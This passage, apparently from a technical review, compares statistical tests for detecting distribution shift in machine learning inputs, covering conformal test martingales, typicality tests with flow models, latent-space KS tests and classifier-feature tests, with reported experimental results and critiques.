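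1 + λ(g(X) − g(Y))

If P = Q, then g(X) and g(Y) have the same expected value, so wealth is multiplied each round by a factor with expected value 1, for any choice based on earlier rounds. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is then at most alpha. For alpha = 0.05, the operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, and can check after every input indefinitely with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

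If P and Q differ, the bettor can increase its wealth by finding a function that separates them. Shekhar and Ramdas use past inputs to estimate the function on which MMD is based. Their test needs no permutations and ends sooner for large shifts than for small ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, bet with a trained predictor instead. Pairing also allows both distributions to change over time, as long as they change together, so an operator could pair each night image with a reference image from the same hour.

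Conformal test martingales, introduced by Vovk and colleagues in 2003, do not need pairs. They reduce each input to a score and compute p, the share of all scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the values of p are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the bettor bets against that. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high p, −1 for a bet on low p and 0 for no bet.

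Suppose that the score is a classifier's uncertainty and that a camera fault has raised it. A bettor who always bets on high ranks might see these five inputs:

| Input | Rank p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.96 |

At this rate, wealth passes 20 at the 14th input. With no shift, each input multiplies wealth by exactly 1 on average, but typical wealth still shrinks by about 4.4% per input, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves less than the starting amount. After 100 unshifted inputs, wealth is typically about 0.01, and detecting a shift that starts at that point takes 35 inputs instead of 14. After 1,000 unshifted inputs, it takes about 220.

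Vovk and colleagues describe this decay and suggest dividing current wealth by its lowest earlier value, a method called CUSUM. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the operator raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c inputs, but false alarms may keep occurring. With one input a second and c = 10,000, the guaranteed average wait is only 2.8 hours.

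A second weakness is that the test adds the scores of new inputs to those it uses for ranking. Vovk and colleagues trained models on white wines and then monitored red ones. In most cases wealth rose steeply, but in some it stopped growing because the red wines had become part of the baseline. If the shift is present from the first input and there are no earlier scores, the test cannot detect it, since the shifted inputs are exchangeable with one another. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, confirmed this in simulations. Even when a few unshifted inputs came first, the test detected only a small fraction of the shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

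### Sequential tests with a fixed reference sample

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows that naively ranking every new score against the same reference sample inflates the false alarm rate, most of all when that sample is small. As in the daily tests, if the reference scores happen to be a little low, new scores will keep ranking a little high, and the test can accumulate evidence of a shift when there is none.

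Their correction reduces the payoff of each bet by an amount proportional to the stake and to the possible error in the reference distribution function. With 1,000 reference scores, that error is at most 0.043 with 95% confidence, so wealth grows steadily only if the average rank is further than 0.043 from 0.5. With alpha at 0.05, the overall chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%, which allows for the 5% of reference samples whose error exceeds 0.043.

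Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact odds of where each new score will fall among the earlier ones. For example, 20 reference scores divide the line into 21 intervals, and the first new score is equally likely to land in any of them. The interval it lands in is probably wider than the others, so the next score lands there with probability 2/22 and in each other interval with probability 1/22. A bet at these odds is fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most alpha, averaged over reference samples.

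They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The score was the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, which measures the classifier's uncertainty. The table gives the number of heavily corrupted images needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials.

| Reference images | Exact odds | Fixed reference with a fee | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | not within 5,000 | 176 |
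| 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

These results come from bets on high or low ranks, which cannot detect a change that is symmetric about the centre. When the standard deviation of N(0, 1) increased to 1.5, these bets almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 inputs, while a bet on ranks near either end almost always did. Splitting the initial wealth between the two kinds of bet lets the test detect both kinds of change.

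A small reference sample limits how often a test can detect a shift without exceeding its false alarm rate. Kuang and Xia prove that if the mean of a normal score moves by μ standard deviations, no test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below 0.05 for every P can detect the shift with probability above Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645), where n is the number of reference scores. With 20 reference scores and μ = 0.3, the limit is 38%, even if monitoring never stops, because more new inputs give a more precise estimate of Q but no more information about P.

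*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the loss of wealth before a late shift by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors. One bettor starts at each input and holds their share as cash until then, so the bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. That bettor's small share delays detection, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. The paper proves that no test with a fixed lifetime limit on false alarms can achieve slower growth.

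One study monitored the entropy of an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 reference images. When heavy corruption began after 8,000 clean images, the study's test needed a median of 51 images to detect it, and the test with a fee needed 245. Every method raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, except the standard test with a growing reference, which reached 10% with 4,000 reference images.

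These sequential guarantees all assume that unshifted inputs are independent or at least exchangeable, so they do not cover correlated inputs. A betting test that predicts that each video frame will resemble the last can accumulate strong evidence of a shift when none has occurred. The tests can also raise alarms for expected changes in the mix of inputs. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) ranks each input only against inputs with the same label, so that a change in class proportions alone creates no evidence. This requires true labels, which an operator often lacks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead reweights the ranks so that the test adapts to mild changes in the inputs and still raises an alarm for changes that it cannot adapt to.

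## Experiments with generative models

A generative model that computes exact densities does not always remove the need for batches, because flagging single inputs with low density can fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues start from the example of Glow, a flow model that was trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 but gives higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set). A flow trained on FashionMNIST, small grey pictures of clothes, likewise gives higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is one of the papers still addressing it.

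The failure runs in one direction. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood, as it should. Jiang (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Deep Generative Models*, explains this with a short argument about exact densities. Let p be the density of CIFAR-10 and q that of SVHN. Neither the KL divergence from p to q nor the one from q to p can be negative, and their sum is

[E_p log p − E_q log p] + [E_q log q − E_p log q] ≥ 0

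where E_p is the average over images from p. In the failing case the first bracket is negative, so the second must be positive, which means that q ranks its own images above those of p. Both directions cannot fail at once.

Larger batches make detection worse if the operator keeps flagging low likelihoods. With RealNVP, another flow, this score's AUROC for distinguishing SVHN from CIFAR-10 was 0.16 on single images and 0.01 on batches of 10. Averaging over a batch makes the score more precise, so it ranks the two sets in the wrong order more consistently.

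### The Gaussian shell

Samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution almost never fall near its densest point. Many flows for small colour images, for example, use the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions as their latent distribution. Its density at the centre is e^1536 times its density at a distance of √3072 ≈ 55.4. But there is so little space near the centre that more than 99% of samples lie in a thin shell, between 53.4 and 57.4 from the centre.

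The typical set generalises the shell to any density p. A batch belongs to it if its average −log p is within a small margin of the entropy, the expected value of −log p. Nearly every large batch drawn from p is in the typical set, but a batch of the most probable inputs is not. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, although it never generated one.

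### The typicality test

For batches of M images, the test that they built on this idea works as follows:

1. Average −log p over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images, with replacement, from a held-out validation set, and record how far each batch's average of −log p is from the estimated entropy.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold, for a false alarm rate of 1%.
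4. Flag a new batch if its own distance exceeds the threshold.

The operator can finish the first three steps before any batch arrives. The entropy could also come from images that the model generates, but in preliminary experiments the training images gave much better detection. With training images, both the entropy and the threshold come from real images, so a flow that fits P imperfectly need not cause false alarms.

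The table gives the share of batches that the typicality test and a KS test on the log-likelihoods each flagged at the 1% level, with Glow as the generative model.

| Trained on | Batches from | Typicality, 2 images | 10 | 25 | KS, 2 images | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (no shift) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
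| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 89% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary t-test on the average log-likelihoods gave almost the same results as the typicality test. For example, it reached 44% on SVHN batches of two. In the hardest case in the table, the flow trained on ImageNet, the KS test did best on batches of 25 images, probably because it compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods while the other two compare only averages.

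The typicality test does poorly when the shifted images have ordinary likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A likely reason is that both collections consist of the same kind of small photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have no classes in common. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces.

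The clearest example came from PixelCNN, a model that generates an image one pixel at a time and gives exact densities. After training on FashionMNIST, it assigned almost the same likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The typicality test and the KS test each flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. MMD flagged all of them, because its kernel compares how each image would change the model's parameters instead of using only the image's likelihood. The typicality test did better on MNIST digits, flagging every batch of 10, while MMD flagged 27% of these and 59% of batches of 25.

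### Why the KS test never rejected two images

The KS test flagged no batch of two images from any data set under any model. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the weak results at this batch size to overlap between the likelihoods of shifted and unshifted images. But the overlap cannot have been large for the flow trained on SVHN, because the typicality test flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 pairs under that model.

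A likelier explanation, which the paper does not give, is the approximate p-value formula, 2 exp(−2x²) with x = √(nm/(n + m)) × D. For a batch of m = 2 and a very large reference sample, the square root is close to √2. Since D is at most 1, the smallest p-value the formula can return is 2 exp(−4) ≈ 0.037. A test that uses this formula can therefore never reject at a level of 0.01, even if both images lie beyond every reference value. Programs often use the approximation when one sample is as large as a training set of 50,000 images.

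An exact calculation removes this limit. If P = Q, the chance that both values fall in the same 7.07% tail of the reference distribution is 2 × 0.0707² = 0.01, so an exact test at the 1% level rejects whenever that happens. With three images, the approximate p-value can reach 0.005 under complete separation, so the problem disappears in that case. An operator with very small batches should therefore compute the p-value exactly or by permutation.

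### House numbers on the shell

A simpler test based on the Gaussian picture measures how far an image's latent code lies from the shell of radius √d. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of this test, the annulus method, with erratic results. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 87% of ImageNet batches of two but only 35% of SVHN batches of 25. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) explained the low SVHN rate with results from its own flow, in which the codes of SVHN images also had lengths concentrated around 55.4 and so lay on the same shell as the codes of CIFAR-10 images.

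A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-density of the latent code and a volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches space around the image. If SVHN codes have the same length as CIFAR-10 codes, the first term is the same for both, and the difference in likelihood comes entirely from the volume term. The centre of the latent space has high density but low probability, because most of the probability lies in a shell around it. SVHN images are not near the centre, so the original explanation does not account for the difference.

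Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) propose in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* that the codes of shifted images lie in particular directions. A standard normal distribution rarely produces codes in any narrow set of directions, even at the typical distance from the centre. As evidence, they rescaled the codes of shifted images to that distance, and the flow still decoded them into nearly the same images. They also found stronger correlations between the latent coordinates of shifted images than between those of unshifted images.

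The same paper shows that doubling the contrast of SVHN images makes their likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 match those of CIFAR-10 images. Neither the likelihood test nor the typicality test can then detect the shift, and the edit requires no access to the model's parameters.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation and blame errors in the estimated density. Typicality is still used despite this criticism, and *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that it gives better detection than likelihood on various benchmarks.

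### Fitting a Gaussian to the batch

If shifted codes differ in direction and correlation, a test should look at more than their length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the codes of a batch, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and compute its KL divergence from the standard normal distribution:

½ (tr Σ − log det Σ + ‖μ‖² − d)

tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the latent coordinates, and det Σ is the determinant. The first two terms change in opposite directions as the variance grows. In a direction where the batch has variance v, they contribute ½(v − ln v − 1) after subtracting that direction's share of d. This is zero at v = 1 and positive when the codes are too spread out or too concentrated.

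The score can be useful even if the codes are not normally distributed. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the normal distribution has the smallest divergence from the standard normal, so the formula gives a lower bound on the codes' true divergence. Many shifted sets produced roughly normal codes. For 2,000 SVHN images under Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a normality test gave a p-value of 0.25.

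Small batches are a problem because a covariance matrix fitted to fewer images than latent dimensions has a determinant of zero, which makes the formula return infinity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore cut each code into shorter pieces, which provides more samples in fewer dimensions. They report AUROCs near 1 for almost every pair of data sets they tried, including data with edited contrast.

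Jiang and colleagues got less consistent results when they reproduced the method on small batches. Because the determinant was zero, they kept only ‖μ‖², the squared length of the average code. With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.29 for batches of 5, 0.35 for batches of 10 and 0.46 for batches of 20.

A likely reason is that the expected squared length of the average of m codes is the squared length of the true mean plus the total variance divided by m. If SVHN codes are less spread out than CIFAR-10 codes, the variance term is smaller for SVHN, and when m is small this difference can outweigh a larger true mean. The rise with batch size fits this explanation, so the low numbers are stronger evidence against the reduced score than against the full divergence test.

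### KS tests along random directions

Jiang and colleagues avoid estimating a covariance matrix by projecting the codes onto random directions, as described earlier. Their method has a one-sample version, GOD1KS, and a two-sample version, GOD2KS:

1. Train a flow on the original data and draw 50 random directions in its latent space.
2. Map each image in the batch to its latent code.
3. Project the codes onto every direction, which gives 50 lists with one number per image.
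4. Compute the KS statistic of each list against a reference. GOD1KS uses N(0, 1) as the reference, and GOD2KS uses the projected codes of the training images.
5. Average the 50 statistics to get the batch's score.

The experiments used 50 random projections for RealNVP, where using more did not improve detection, and 100 or 200 for Glow. Replacing the random projections with a trained autoencoder that produced the same number of features made detection worse.

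The table gives AUROCs for batches of 10. "Divergence" is the reduced version of the test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and LSUN contains images of scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms.

| Flow | Trained on | Shifted data | Typicality | Divergence | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
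| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| RealNVP | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
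| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

GOD2KS often does worse than one of the older scores, but it never fails completely. Over all 17 pairs of data sets, its lowest AUROC at this batch size was 0.65 with RealNVP and 0.58 with Glow. The typicality test fell to 0.46 and 0.14, and the divergence score to 0.29 and 0.04. An operator who does not know which shift to expect therefore has good reason to prefer GOD2KS.

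A goodness-of-fit test such as GOD1KS can fail when the flow is imperfect. With Glow trained on SVHN, GOD1KS had an AUROC of 0.01 for detecting CIFAR-10, which means that the codes of CIFAR-10 images looked more like the standard normal distribution than the codes of SVHN images did. GOD2KS had an AUROC of 0.99 with the same flow.

With RealNVP, Jiang reports that GOD2KS reached an AUROC of 1.00 on LSUN with batches of 100 images. Jiang attributes the difficulty at smaller batch sizes to LSUN's pixel means and variances, which nearly match those of CIFAR-10. With Glow, the AUROC of GOD2KS fell from 0.60 to 0.58 to 0.55 as the batch grew from 5 to 20, while that of the typicality test reached 0.99.

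Two further experiments used other kinds of shift. In the first, one class of CIFAR-10 was the original data and the other nine were the shifted data. With batches of 10, GOD2KS had AUROCs from 0.63 for cats to 0.97 for airplanes and ships. In the second, Jiang and colleagues trained RealNVP on ten-second strips of brain signals and tested it on heart signals. GOD2KS had an AUROC of 0.92, GOD1KS 0.50 and the typicality test 0.15. The researchers randomly divided strips from only four overnight recordings between training and testing, so the score for signals from a new patient might well be lower.

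### How much these scores say about a real alarm

The average of 50 KS statistics has no p-value or threshold, and Jiang and colleagues use it only to rank batches. Even with a perfect flow and no shift, the KS statistic of ten values against N(0, 1) averages about 0.26, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. An operator could set a threshold as the typicality test does, by scoring many batches of held-out images and taking a high percentile of the scores. Flagging unusually low scores as well would catch the cases where GOD1KS has an AUROC near 0, because in those cases shifted batches almost always score lower than unshifted ones.

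The choice of flow may also have favoured Jiang and colleagues' method, GOD2KS. They picked the number of training epochs that gave GOD2KS its best results, then ran the other methods on the same flows. For Glow, this was 2 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 on SVHN. Choosing the number of epochs this way requires examples of a shift, which an operator usually lacks before deployment.

The shifts in these experiments are very large. A shift in the mean code becomes much smaller when projected onto a random direction. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 13 inputs, and for a typical random direction in 3,072 dimensions to show a shift that large, the mean code must move by about 55, which is the radius of the shell. Replacing photographs of animals with house numbers may move the codes that far, but a slightly different camera would probably move them far less. Good results with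 ten images therefore don't imply similar results for milder shifts.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to single images by rotating, cropping and recolouring each test image to produce 40 versions, then scoring these as a batch. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, GOD1KS reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.16 for the likelihood. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on faces and 0.46 on LSUN, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the approach works for only some shifts.

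### Latent codes against raw pixels

GOD2KS can also project the pixels directly, without a flow, so Jiang and colleagues could measure what the flow contributes. With batches of 10 inputs and 50 projection directions, they got the following AUROCs.

| Original data | Shifted data | Glow codes | RealNVP codes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
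| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A flow adds no information, so the gain must come from making the shift easier for random projections to detect. Jiang suggests that background, lighting and texture mask the differences between raw images, and that a flow compresses this irrelevant variation.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a random projection of raw pixels mostly reflects a few high-variance directions, such as overall brightness. A flow evens out these variances. If this is the main effect, linearly rescaling the pixels would provide much of the benefit without a neural network.

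A flow that generates more realistic images does not reliably detect distribution shift better. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Glow and a larger one on CIFAR-10, and the larger one generated much more realistic images. On SVHN, GOD2KS scored 0.99 with the small model and 0.95 with the large one. The gap was wider for RealNVP models trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where GOD2KS scored 0.99 with a model that generated blurred faces and 0.88 with one that generated clearer faces.

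Longer training had mixed effects. GOD2KS improved from 0.78 to 0.88 when the larger RealNVP was trained on CelebA for 200 epochs instead of 10, but fell from 0.96 to 0.84 when the larger Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs instead of 5. Training uses no shifted data, so it may bring the codes of shifted images closer to a normal distribution along with those of the original data. This would make the shift harder to detect, because detection depends on the difference between the two sets of codes.

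### Checking the flow before testing the batch

These experiments lose information by relying on a single statistic, and they lack a calibrated null hypothesis. Later work addresses both weaknesses. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (Osada, 2023) attributes the failures of the latent typicality test to the lost information, since the test reduces a whole latent code to its norm.

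*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* combines the typicality test with Rao's score test, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Training drives the average gradient on the original data towards zero, so a large gradient on new data suggests a shift even when the likelihood is ordinary. Fisher's method merges the two p-values by adding their logarithms, and the combination was more accurate overall. However, the standard threshold for Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, which may not be true of two statistics from the same model and batch.

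Another remedy is to use every coordinate of the code. If a code comes from the standard normal distribution, its 3,072 coordinates are independent draws from N(0, 1), so even a single image provides a large sample for a KS test. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) uses normality tests of this kind to judge latent codes, and argues that a code whose length is likely under the normal distribution may not decode into a plausible image. It rejects codes with a p-value below 0.001, which for 3,072 coordinates corresponds to a KS gap of about 0.035. The test ignores the order of the coordinates.

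Kurscheidt and Vergari address the second weakness in their goodness-of-fit test for flows, presented at ICML in 2026. GOD1KS assumes that a flow turns the original data into standard normal codes, and an operator running it gets no warning when this is false. Kurscheidt and Vergari can detect the problem by checking whether p-values on held-out data are uniform. For the Glow models on which GOD1KS failed, p-values from a test of this kind would probably have bunched near zero on unshifted images, so the operator could have discarded the one-sample test before deployment, without seeing any shifted data.

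This makes a one-sample latent test usable with a known false alarm rate, which the averaged KS scores do not have. It also avoids storing or resampling reference codes for every batch. But a flow that passes the check may still detect shifts poorly, since fit concerns only the original data. Kurscheidt and Vergari require a sufficiently good fit for their detector, which is consistent with the finding that better generators sometimes detect shifts less well, because good fit makes the p-values meaningful while power depends on where the flow sends the shifted images.

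When no flow fits well enough, an operator can allow for the misfit in the null hypothesis. *An end-to-end pipeline for uncertainty-aware validation of generative AI*, written for the physical sciences, trains an ensemble of flows and accounts for their disagreement in a learned goodness-of-fit test. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) examines a version that freezes independently trained flows and combines them in a weighted mixture with uncertain weights. The null hypothesis is then that some such mixture produced the data, so a misfit that reweighting the flows can correct no longer triggers an alarm. This reduces the test's power, because it also misses any real shift that resembles the disagreement between the flows.

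## Experiments with classifiers' features

A classifier computes features for every input it labels, so testing those features does not require training a separate flow. Most experiments start from a labelled image collection. Researchers alter some of the images, or replace them with images from another source, and measure how often a test detects the change.

### Ten simulated shifts on small images

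Rabanser and colleagues compared the common combinations of features and tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the test set in ten ways. Three added Gaussian noise at different strengths, and three combined rotation, displacement and enlargement at different strengths. Another made adversarial changes, which are tiny edits computed to make the classifier err. The last three removed images of one class, combined that removal with changed images, or kept only images of one class. The share of affected images was 10%, 50% or 100%. Each test compared between 10 and 10,000 of these images with unaltered validation images at alpha = 0.05, on five random splits of the data.

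The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, averaged over all the shifts and both data sets. The kernel tests used at most 1,000 images.

| Features and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
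| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |

KS tests on the ten softmax outputs did best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction is conservative. The classifier helped most with small batches, and at 10,000 images KS tests on raw pixels were only seven points behind. Using only the predicted class instead of the softmax outputs halved the detection rate at 100 images. The trained domain classifier did poorly on small batches because, with 100 images, it has only 50 for training and 50 for testing.

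Some of these differences could easily be chance, such as the gap between 47% for KS on softmax outputs and 43% for MMD on the untrained autoencoder. The gap between 47% and 21% is too large for that. Five splits, three shares and two data sets make 30 tests for each kind of shift and batch size, so a detection rate near 50% for one kind has a standard error of about nine points. The overall averages come from about 300 tests, but these are not independent, because the splits reuse the same trained networks.

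### Strength of the shift and share of altered images

The average detection rates also depend on which shifts are tested. With 10,000 images, the KS tests on softmax outputs detected the strongest noise in every run and the weakest in 10% of runs. The weakest noise had a standard deviation of 1, which would be invisible if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Leaving out the two weaker noise levels would raise the average at this batch size from about 80% to 94%. With 100 images, the tests detected 82% of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues class as large, 38% of the medium ones and 14% of the small ones.

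Removing a class is a good check on the batch-size formula because we can calculate the gap in advance. If we remove all images of class 0, no image in the batch has a high output for that class, but a tenth of the reference sample does, so the gap is about 0.1. Removing half of them leaves a gap of 0.047, and removing a tenth leaves 0.009. With 10,000 validation images as the reference and a Bonferroni correction for ten outputs, the KS threshold is 0.124 for a batch of 200, 0.079 for 500, 0.057 for 1,000 and 0.024 for 10,000. The tests should detect none of the three removals at 200 images, one at 500 and two at 10,000. The measured detection rates were 7%, 33% and 70%.

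With 100 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 25% of shifts when 10% of the images changed, 53% when half changed and 64% when all did. The 25% is inflated by two of the ten kinds of shift, which did not depend on the share being varied. In one, every image came from class 0, and in the other, half the images were always rotated, moved or enlarged. The tests detected all of the first kind and 93% of the second. Without these two, the detection rate for the other eight is below 10%, barely above the false alarm rate. This agrees with the theory, since changing a tenth of the images can open a gap of at most 0.1 between the distributions, which takes about 300 images to detect with ten outputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit this case better.

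They also ran the tests where they expected no shift. One dataset contained photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The tests detected no shift when both samples mixed all the angles, but a clear shift when each sample covered half of the turn, although the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. On MNIST, the tests detected a difference between the official training and test sets. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open. A KS test on each pixel of the sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Choosing the sixes after looking at the data is a form of multiple testing, but the p-value stays far below the threshold even when multiplied by ten, for the ten digits.

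A likely cause is that different people wrote the two sets of digits and each person wrote many of them, so the images are grouped by writer, just as scans can be grouped by patient.

### Counting confident predictions

Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduce each input to a single number, a confidence score equal to 1 minus the entropy of the softmax output. They call the share of inputs whose score exceeds a given threshold the coverage. Their detector works as follows:

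1. Choose ten target coverages between 10% and just under 100%.
2. For each target, search the reference scores for a threshold that gives this coverage, and compute a lower bound on the threshold's true coverage under P. The bound allows for the size of the reference sample and fails with a probability of at most 1%.
3. For each new batch, compute the share of inputs that exceed each threshold.
4. Where this share is at or below the bound, record the shortfall. Average over the ten thresholds, counting zero where there is no shortfall.
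5. Use a t-test to decide whether the average is above zero.

For example, suppose the bound for one threshold is 50% and only 31 of 100 new inputs exceed that threshold. The shortfall is then 0.19, and the test adds it to the shortfalls at the other nine thresholds. Using several thresholds matters because a shift may affect only part of the range. In a batch of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the shortfall was zero at 90% coverage and largest at about 40%. Using a single threshold worked relatively poorly in the experiments.

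The experiments used 49,000 ImageNet validation images as the reference and drew batches from the remaining 1,000, using 15 random splits. The shifts included noise, small rotations, zooming out, adversarial changes, ImageNet-O, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the shifts for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. "Embeddings" are the features from the last layer before the class scores.

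| Method | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage detector | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| KS on embeddings | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| MMD on softmax outputs | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| t-test on entropy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

On ViT-T, a small vision transformer, the coverage detector had a larger lead at 10 images, scoring 0.89 against 0.69 for the best alternative. On MobileNetV3-S, a compact network, KS on softmax outputs scored higher than the coverage detector at 20 images, 0.84 against 0.80. Above 200 images, the two methods were nearly equal on all three networks.

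Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector probably leads at small batch sizes because it tests one number instead of 1,000. By the batch-size formula, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 46 images with one feature and 132 with 1,000. A KS test on the entropy alone would have the same advantage, but they did not run one. Their detector is close to such a test, since each shortfall is a gap between two cumulative distribution functions at one point. But it counts gaps in only one direction, so the statistic stays at zero if a shift makes the classifier more confident at every level.

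The p-values need more caution than the AUROCs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect every bound to hold on an unshifted batch, but the bounds concern coverage over the whole distribution, and coverage in a small batch varies much more. If the true coverage is 50%, fewer than five of ten inputs exceed the threshold in 38% of unshifted batches. The t-test also treats the results at ten thresholds as if they came from ten separate sets of inputs, although they all come from the same set. A rough calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 20% at alpha = 0.05 for batches of up to 100. An operator could avoid this excess by using unshifted batches to set the threshold for raising an alarm, as the typicality test does.

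### What the detector saves

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the speed of their detector with that of KS tests on softmax outputs, using a reference sample of a million inputs and a batch of ten. Their detector took 0.0005 seconds per decision, and the KS tests took 95 seconds. The detector is faster because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds, while their KS tests process the whole reference sample again for each batch.

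Much of that computation is avoidable. The reference values do not change, so the operator can sort them once. Each new value then needs a search of only about 20 steps in a sorted list of a million, or about 200,000 steps in total for ten inputs and 1,000 outputs. A batch of ten also does not need a million reference inputs, since cutting the reference sample to 10,000 raises the KS threshold by only 0.05%. The coverage detector still needs far less memory, which matters on a small device, but an operator with an ordinary server has little reason to choose a test by these timings.

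### Pooling the scores of pointwise detectors

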